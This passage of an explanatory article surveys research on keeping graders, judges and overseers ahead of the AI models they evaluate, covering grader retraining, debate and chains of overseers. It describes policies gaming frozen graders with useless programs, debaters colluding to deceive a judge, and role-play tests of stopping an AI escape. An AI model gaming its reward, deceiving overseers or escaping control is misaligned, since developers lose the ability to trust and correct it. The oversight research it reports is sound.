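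Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They have the model write answers with the criteria in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee but leaves room for a useful hint. The measure can't identify which answers are wrong, and it depends on the same list of criteria, with the same omissions.

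A panel also loses its independence if developers use it too often. Choosing the best of many training runs by the panel's score favours runs whose errors the panel misses. A developer who uses one panel to decide when to stop training needs different graders, or people, to measure the result.

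## Making the grader stronger as the generator improves

A developer who finds that a grader has fallen behind the generator can stop training the generator or improve the grader. Improving the grader means either retraining it on the generator's recent outputs or having other models help it grade. Retraining helps only if the new labels contain information the old grader lacked, and the systems below get those labels in very different ways.

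### Frozen and updated graders

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, had one model both solve mathematics problems and check the solutions, without an answer key. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem. The next step depends on how many of them agree on the most common answer:

- **At least 60% agree:** the most common answer becomes the label. The generator trains on it, and the checker learns to accept that answer and reject others.
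- **Between 40% and 60% agree:** the generator trains on the most common answer, and the system skips the checking.
- **Fewer than 40% agree:** the checker examines each of the five most common answers eight times. An answer passes if more than half of its checks approve it, and the passing answer with the most votes becomes the label. If none passes, the system skips the problem.

The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B in this way twice, once with a checker that kept learning and once with a checker frozen at the start. On AIME25, a set of competition problems, the generator reached 18.2% accuracy with the updated checker and 9.8% with the frozen one. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was 47.0% with the updated checker, 28.8% with the frozen one, and 31.6% before training. The generator trained with the frozen checker also did worse than the other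 on the remaining four benchmarks.

The frozen checker's error rate rose above 35% as the generator changed, while the updated checker's fell. Part of that fall may only reflect the updated checker learning to give its verdict in the required format. Across six benchmarks, the full system averaged 42.5%, compared with 32.7% for training on majority votes alone and 45.6% for training on the true answers.

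### Deciding when to retrain

Retraining the grader takes time and often needs people, so a developer has to decide when it is worth doing. VeriFine, a system from Nvidia and several universities, has an explicit rule for this. In *VERIFINE*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the system to train a model that describes the situation shown in a car's camera images and plans the car's next movement.

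The judge is Claude Opus 5 with a rubric of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the planned movement is safe and whether the reasoning mentions everything in the scene that matters. It takes 21 seconds per output, which is far too slow for reinforcement learning, so a small model learns to imitate the judge's verdicts and takes 0.07 seconds per output.

Every 150 training steps, the system also scores the policy on 2,134 fixed driving scenes with a separate evaluator. This evaluator never changes, and it compares the policy's reasoning with reasoning that human experts have checked. The system looks for two signs that the judge is holding the policy back:

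1. The policy's average improvement over the last four checks is close to zero.
2. The judge's scores and the fixed evaluator's scores have changed by different amounts. If the judge's average has risen by 3 points and the evaluator's by 0.2, the discrepancy is 2.8.

The rule can still trigger needless retraining if the audit's evaluator measures something other than what the judge is supposed to judge.

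Once the rule calls for an update, an AI agent picks outputs from the latest policy on which the judge's verdicts are uncertain, inconsistent or especially important. Human experts score them. The agent then rewrites details of the rubric and keeps a change only if it makes the judge agree more with the experts on the new cases without agreeing much less on the old ones. When progress stalls, the agent shows the experts the remaining disagreements and the judge's explanations. The experts can correct the judge, clarify the rubric or change their own scores.

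The first judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with experts' scores on ordinary driving scenes. On a later set of difficult scenes, such as pedestrians stepping into the car's lane, the correlation was only 0.07. After the update it was 0.74. The drop to 0.07 probably exaggerates how far the judge had fallen behind, because the researchers built the later set to emphasise new failures and disagreements between judge and experts.

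A separate comparison gives better evidence that the updates helped. Each policy in the table started from the same model and had the same training budget. The fixed evaluator scored each policy from 0 to 100.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Random training examples | Examples chosen with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second judge | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third judge | 68.5 | 71.6 |

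The untrained policy scored 60.6, so with random examples, training against the first judge made it slightly worse, while training against the third improved it by 8 points. When the examples were chosen well, much of the first judge's weakness did not show in the results.

The evaluator is not fully independent of the judge, because it was trained on about 500,000 scores that Claude, GPT and Gemini models had given using a similar rubric. Its correlation with human experts is 0.82, so it is a reasonable measure, but it could share some of the judge's mistakes and reward the policy for them.

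### Retraining on labels from execution

When a program can test an output, running that test can supply labels without experts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) begins by studying this in a toy setting. Each task has a hidden program made of four operations, such as adding 1, doubling or squaring. A candidate program's true reward is the share of eight test cases on which it gives the right output. The grader predicts this reward without running the candidate, using the candidate's length and which operations appear in it, singly and in neighbouring pairs.

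In each round, the grader ranks 512 candidates. The system runs the top 32, adds the results to the grader's training data and refits the grader. Over ten rounds, the true reward of the programs the grader selected rose from 0.154 to 0.306. With a frozen grader, it fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

Running the highest-ranked candidates is a good way to find the grader's mistakes, because programs it overrates tend to be near the top. In this toy setting, 150 labels on top-ranked programs improved the grader more than 1,500 labels on random programs did. A larger version gave a similar result with 300 and 3,000 labels. But the advantage disappeared on human-written Python programs, where one grader had to cover many unrelated problems, and the researchers don't know why.

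They also tested whether a generator could keep getting inflated scores despite the updates. One search program had information about the retraining and moved to untested kinds of candidate after each update. Its scores ended up 0.26 too high on average with the frozen grader, but only 0.04 too high with the retrained one.

The most relevant test used real reinforcement learning. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small Qwen model for 400 steps to write Python programs, using a simple learned grader's scores as the reward. Every 25 steps, they refitted the grader on a tenth of the recent outputs, labeled either by running the programs' tests or by a language-model judge.

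| Source of the reward | Grader's score at the end | True score at the end | Best true score during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen grader | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Grader retrained on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Grader retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen grader, the policy ended up writing very short, useless programs that the grader scored highly. Retraining the grader on the judge's labels prevented much of the damage, even though those labels were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining it on test results worked even better. The method would be most useful where a true check is too slow or expensive to run on every output.

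Each kind of run was done only once, and something besides the grader's mistakes also affected the scores, since even the run that used the tests as its reward finished well below its best result. The researchers had hoped to use the size of the grader's errors on tested outputs to decide when to retrain it, but it had almost no correlation (0.06) with how inflated the scores were. Retraining on a fixed schedule worked in this experiment, but retraining only when those errors were large would not have.

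Correcting a grader's scores can reduce its average error without improving how it ranks outputs. Reddy M and Karmakar fitted a formula that converted a language-model judge's scores into expected test results. It cut the judge's average error by 30%, but the converted score always rises with the original, so the ranking of programs stays the same. If the judge gives a faulty program 0.9 and a sound one 0.8, the faulty program still ranks higher after the conversion. The judge was also too harsh on average, so the correction raised its scores and made its worst overestimates larger.

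Listing the judge's past mistakes in its prompt didn't help either, and its average error rose from 0.35 to 0.40. A separate model trained on the judge's score and features of the code reduced the error to 0.15.

### Training challenger, solver and judge together

Neither execution nor a majority vote can settle whether one resignation letter is better than another. J-Zero extends self-play to such requests by training a judge alongside the challenger and solver. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, who work at the Korean university KAIST and at Google DeepMind, started the challenger and solver from the same model. The judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each iteration has three stages:

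1. The challenger trains for five steps. Its reward is 1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's answers, less a penalty for repetitive tasks.
2. The solver trains for 15 steps to raise the judge's score. The system chooses tasks on which the scores of the solver's answers vary most.
3. The judge trains for eight steps on pairs of answers in which one is presumed to be better.

The system assumes that one answer in each pair is better, based on how the models produced the two answers. It doesn't let the judge choose, since that would only reinforce the judge's existing preferences. In half of the pairs, the system assumes that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks. In the other half, the challenger splits the task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The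 system assumes that this combined answer is better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))),

where s₁ is the judge's score for the preferred answer and s₂ its score for the other. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the direction of the label, whether or not the label is right.

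Many of the labels were wrong at first. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 choose the better answer in each pair. In the first iteration, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that preferred the solver to the challenger, but only 21.1% of those that preferred the combined answer. Since the judge trained on equal numbers of both, only about 55% of its labels were right by this measure. The combined answers were better than the single attempts from the fourth iteration onward, and later won 70% to 80% of comparisons. Over the same period, the solver's win rate against the challenger fell to about 66%, because the tasks had become hard for both.

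The results were good despite the poor start. The table gives average benchmark scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. An answer key or a program checks the first group of tasks, and other AI models judge the open-ended ones.

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero at its best | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
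| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero improved for ten iterations, while R-Zero peaked after two. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge kept up for three iterations and then levelled off. Updating the judge helped, but most of the improvement came from training against a capable reward model. The gains were much smaller with a Llama model, whose scores rose from 44.1 to 46.0 on checkable tasks and from 17.0 to 17.3 on open-ended ones.

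On a separate test of reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This suggests that training reduced a known weakness, the judge's preference for polished answers. But the challenger's reward is high whenever the judge gives the solver a low score, so the challenger is rewarded as much for a task on which the judge underrates good answers as for one that the solver can't do.

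### When grader and generator share an error

Each of these systems can correct only the mistakes that its source of labels reveals.

| System | Source of the grader's new labels | Mistake that retraining can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Shan and colleagues | The model's own votes | A wrong answer that most attempts share |
| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | Human experts | A mistake the experts also make |
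| Reddy M and Karmakar | Running programs | A fault the tests don't cover |
| Chu and colleagues | How each answer was produced | A flaw common to both answers in a pair |

Retraining is riskiest when the labels come from the generator. A popular wrong answer can become the label and grow more common, as in R-Zero. In the system of Li, Shan and colleagues, the checker also learns to approve that answer if at least 60% of the solutions agree on it. If the checker used to reject the answer, retraining has made the checker worse.

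The damage can spread to problems the model is less sure about. Suppose that on another problem, 35% of attempts make the same mistake and 30% get the right answer. The original checker would have rejected the wrong answer and passed the right one. The retrained checker passes both, and the wrong one becomes the label because it has more votes. The generator and checker now agree more often, so the damage can't be detected from their agreement.

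In this system the risk is greater because the generator and checker are the same network, so an update to one changes the other. A separate judge, as in J-Zero, is less likely to begin with the solver's mistakes. It can still learn those mistakes if the labels favour them, and a judge from another company may have learned the same mistake from similar data. VeriFine and the experiments with executed programs can correct a mistake that every model shares, because people or tests can contradict all the models.

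### Critiques and smaller questions

A grader can also get help without retraining if another model critiques the output. The critic points out a possible fault, so the grader only has to judge that objection instead of finding the fault itself. In the earlier problem about two random primes, GPT-4o overlooked the case in which both players pick 2, and the grader accepted its solution. A critic would only have to point out that 2 + 2 is even, which the grader could check immediately.

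Using a critic works if it finds faults the grader would have missed and the grader can tell real faults from invented ones. A critic rewarded for raising objections could lead a weak grader to reject good answers, which lowers the grader's true positive rate (TPR).

The checker in Li, Shan and colleagues' system works much like a critic, with instructions to put a proposed answer back into the problem and look for a contradiction. When the model's votes were widely split, choosing labels with this checker made them up to about 5 percentage points more accurate than using a majority vote. The advantage was close to zero when agreement was moderate and vanished when agreement was high. A critique from the same model therefore helped most when the model was visibly unsure, and did little to correct mistakes it made consistently.

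Splitting a judgement into smaller questions can also make each one easy enough for a weak grader, but the errors add up. Suppose an answer has five parts, and the grader accepts 95% of correct parts and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If it accepts an answer only when every part passes, it accepts 77% of fully correct answers (0.95⁵), so its true positive rate (TPR) is much lower than for a single part. Its true negative rate (TNR) is slightly higher, at 84% for answers with one wrong part, because it sometimes rejects a correct part as well.

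Splitting also misses faults in how the parts combine. A holiday plan can have a suitable hotel, good day trips and pleasant restaurants and still cost twice the budget, so someone has to check the total cost.

Splitting a grader's task into smaller questions doesn't automatically make it more accurate. For VeriFine, Zhou, Luo and colleagues trained one version of a small judge to predict the answer to each question in the rubric and another to predict only the overall score. The two versions' scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.82 and 0.81, respectively. The researchers preferred the first version because it shows why an output lost marks, which helps in choosing training examples and revising the rubric.

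J-Zero's early labels had a related problem that came from the generator. Splitting a task and combining the partial answers usually gave a worse result until the solver was good enough at the parts. A developer who uses split answers as a standard for the grader should therefore first check that those answers are better.

### How a debate works

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The judge can be weaker than both. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used debates with three rounds. Suppose the players in the problem about primes each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the judge has to decide whether the probability of an even sum is 13/18 or 25/36.

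1. The developer assigns 13/18 to one debater and 25/36 to the other. Neither can change sides.
2. In the opening round, the debater for 13/18 adds two cases, both players picking odd primes (25/36) and both picking 2 (1/36). The opponent sees this argument and replies that an even sum requires two odd primes, which gives 25/36.
3. In the next round, the debater for 13/18 answers that 2 + 2 = 4, which is even. The opponent changes the argument and says that the players can't both pick 2.
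4. In the last round, the debater for 13/18 points out that each player picks from the full list, so nothing prevents them from choosing the same prime. The opponent has no good reply and repeats that both numbers should be different.
5. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides.

At the start, the judge had to solve a probability problem or notice a missing case in someone else's solution. By the end, it only has to decide whether the wording of the problem allows both players to pick 2. The argument for debate is that a false answer rests on at least one false claim, and an opponent who wants to win has reason to find that claim and keep the judge's attention on it.

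Debate can still fail. The debater with the false answer may steer the argument towards a claim that the judge can't check, and some false answers are easier to defend than the truth. Engels and colleagues also point out that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes.

The experiments used 13 models as judges and debaters on 20 questions from each of four collections. Some questions concerned long texts that the judges couldn't see. Stronger judges did better on three of the collections, which cover common misconceptions, stories and logic puzzles. The strength of the debaters made little difference. Encouragingly, more capable debaters didn't fool the judges more often, presumably because they also argued better for the true answer.

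On the fourth collection, made up of ordinary yes-or-no questions, neither the judges' strength nor the debaters' made much difference. The samples are also small. A judge that guesses on 20 two-option questions will score between 30% and 70% about 95% of the time, so only the trend across many models means much. Engels and colleagues don't report how the judges would have done without a debate, so their experiments show that a stronger judge is usually better at judging debates, but not that debate makes a weak judge more accurate. The paper cites earlier studies, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, in which interacting with a stronger model could improve a judge's accuracy.

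### Predicting success from ability

Engels and colleagues wanted to predict how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the stronger model wins, and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)),

where O is the overseer's rating in the game and S is the stronger model's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance. An advantage of 200 points gives the overseer 76%, and an advantage of 400 points gives it 91%.

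A model's rating in one game isn't the same as its general ability. As a measure of general ability, the researchers use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They then propose that the rating in a game follows a curve with two plateaus:

- Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't really play, so its rating stays at a minimum.
- Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, the rating rises in a straight line. Its slope is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability.
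- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, and its rating stays at a maximum.

They tested the curve on a simple game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win by answering each move of k with 5 − k, which brings the total to the next of these numbers and finally to 21. The weakest models wrote programs that played badly, and stronger models wrote programs that played better. Once a model had found the winning strategy, further ability couldn't improve its play.

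If the overseer's rating rises faster with general ability than the stronger model's does, overseeing gets easier as both improve. In the debates, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed almost flat. A more capable grader brings no benefit, however, if it is already on the upper plateau of the curve relating rating to ability, or still on the lower one.

### Chains of overseers

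A large gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees might be easier to handle in several smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. The chain works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the game favours overseers so much that this first overseer still has a 200-point advantage over it in the game. Both slopes are 1. At equal general ability, an overseer would then have an advantage of 600 points, and every point by which the other model is more capable takes one away. With n equal steps, each overseer faces a model 400/n points more capable, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

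p(n) = (1 + 10^(−(600 − 400/n)/400))^(−n).

| Steps | Gap in ability at each step | Overseer's advantage in the game | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 91% | 83% |
| 3 | 133 | 467 | 94% | 82% |
| 4 | 100 | 500 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 40 | 560 | 96% | 68% |

Going from one step to two makes each step so much safer that the whole chain becomes safer. After that, each additional step improves safety less but adds another chance to fail. Even an overseer as capable as the model it oversees would win only 97% of the time here, because its advantage can't exceed 600 points, so a chain with enough steps is almost certain to fail.

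Chains also don't help in a game that gives overseers no advantage at equal ability. If the gap is again 400 points but the first overseer is 400 points behind in the game, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps would each succeed 24% of the time, so the chain would succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case.

They then used their measured slopes to estimate how well the best chain would work for a gap of 400 points. For debate, the estimate was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates for the other games were 13.5% for finding a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play.

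All of these estimates extend the measured lines beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, so the researchers never observed a gap of 400. The estimates also assume that no model reaches a plateau. Most of the experiments took place between February and April 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, so the slopes may have changed.

The tasks were short. A debate lasted three rounds and covered one question with a definite answer, while a developer might need to oversee an agent that works for days and changes hundreds of files. The models also deceived their overseers only because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned deception during training might behave differently.

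The formula for chains also assumes that steps fail independently. If two steps each fail 9% of the time, the chain succeeds 91% of the time when they always fail together and 82% of the time when they never do. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so they did not measure how failures combine. The chain also requires the stronger model in one game to be trustworthy enough to oversee the next one, and a win in the first game doesn't make it so.

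The games also involved no training between rounds, so no model could learn from its losses. A model trained against a debate judge might still mislead it, even if persuasive models could not do so in a single contest.
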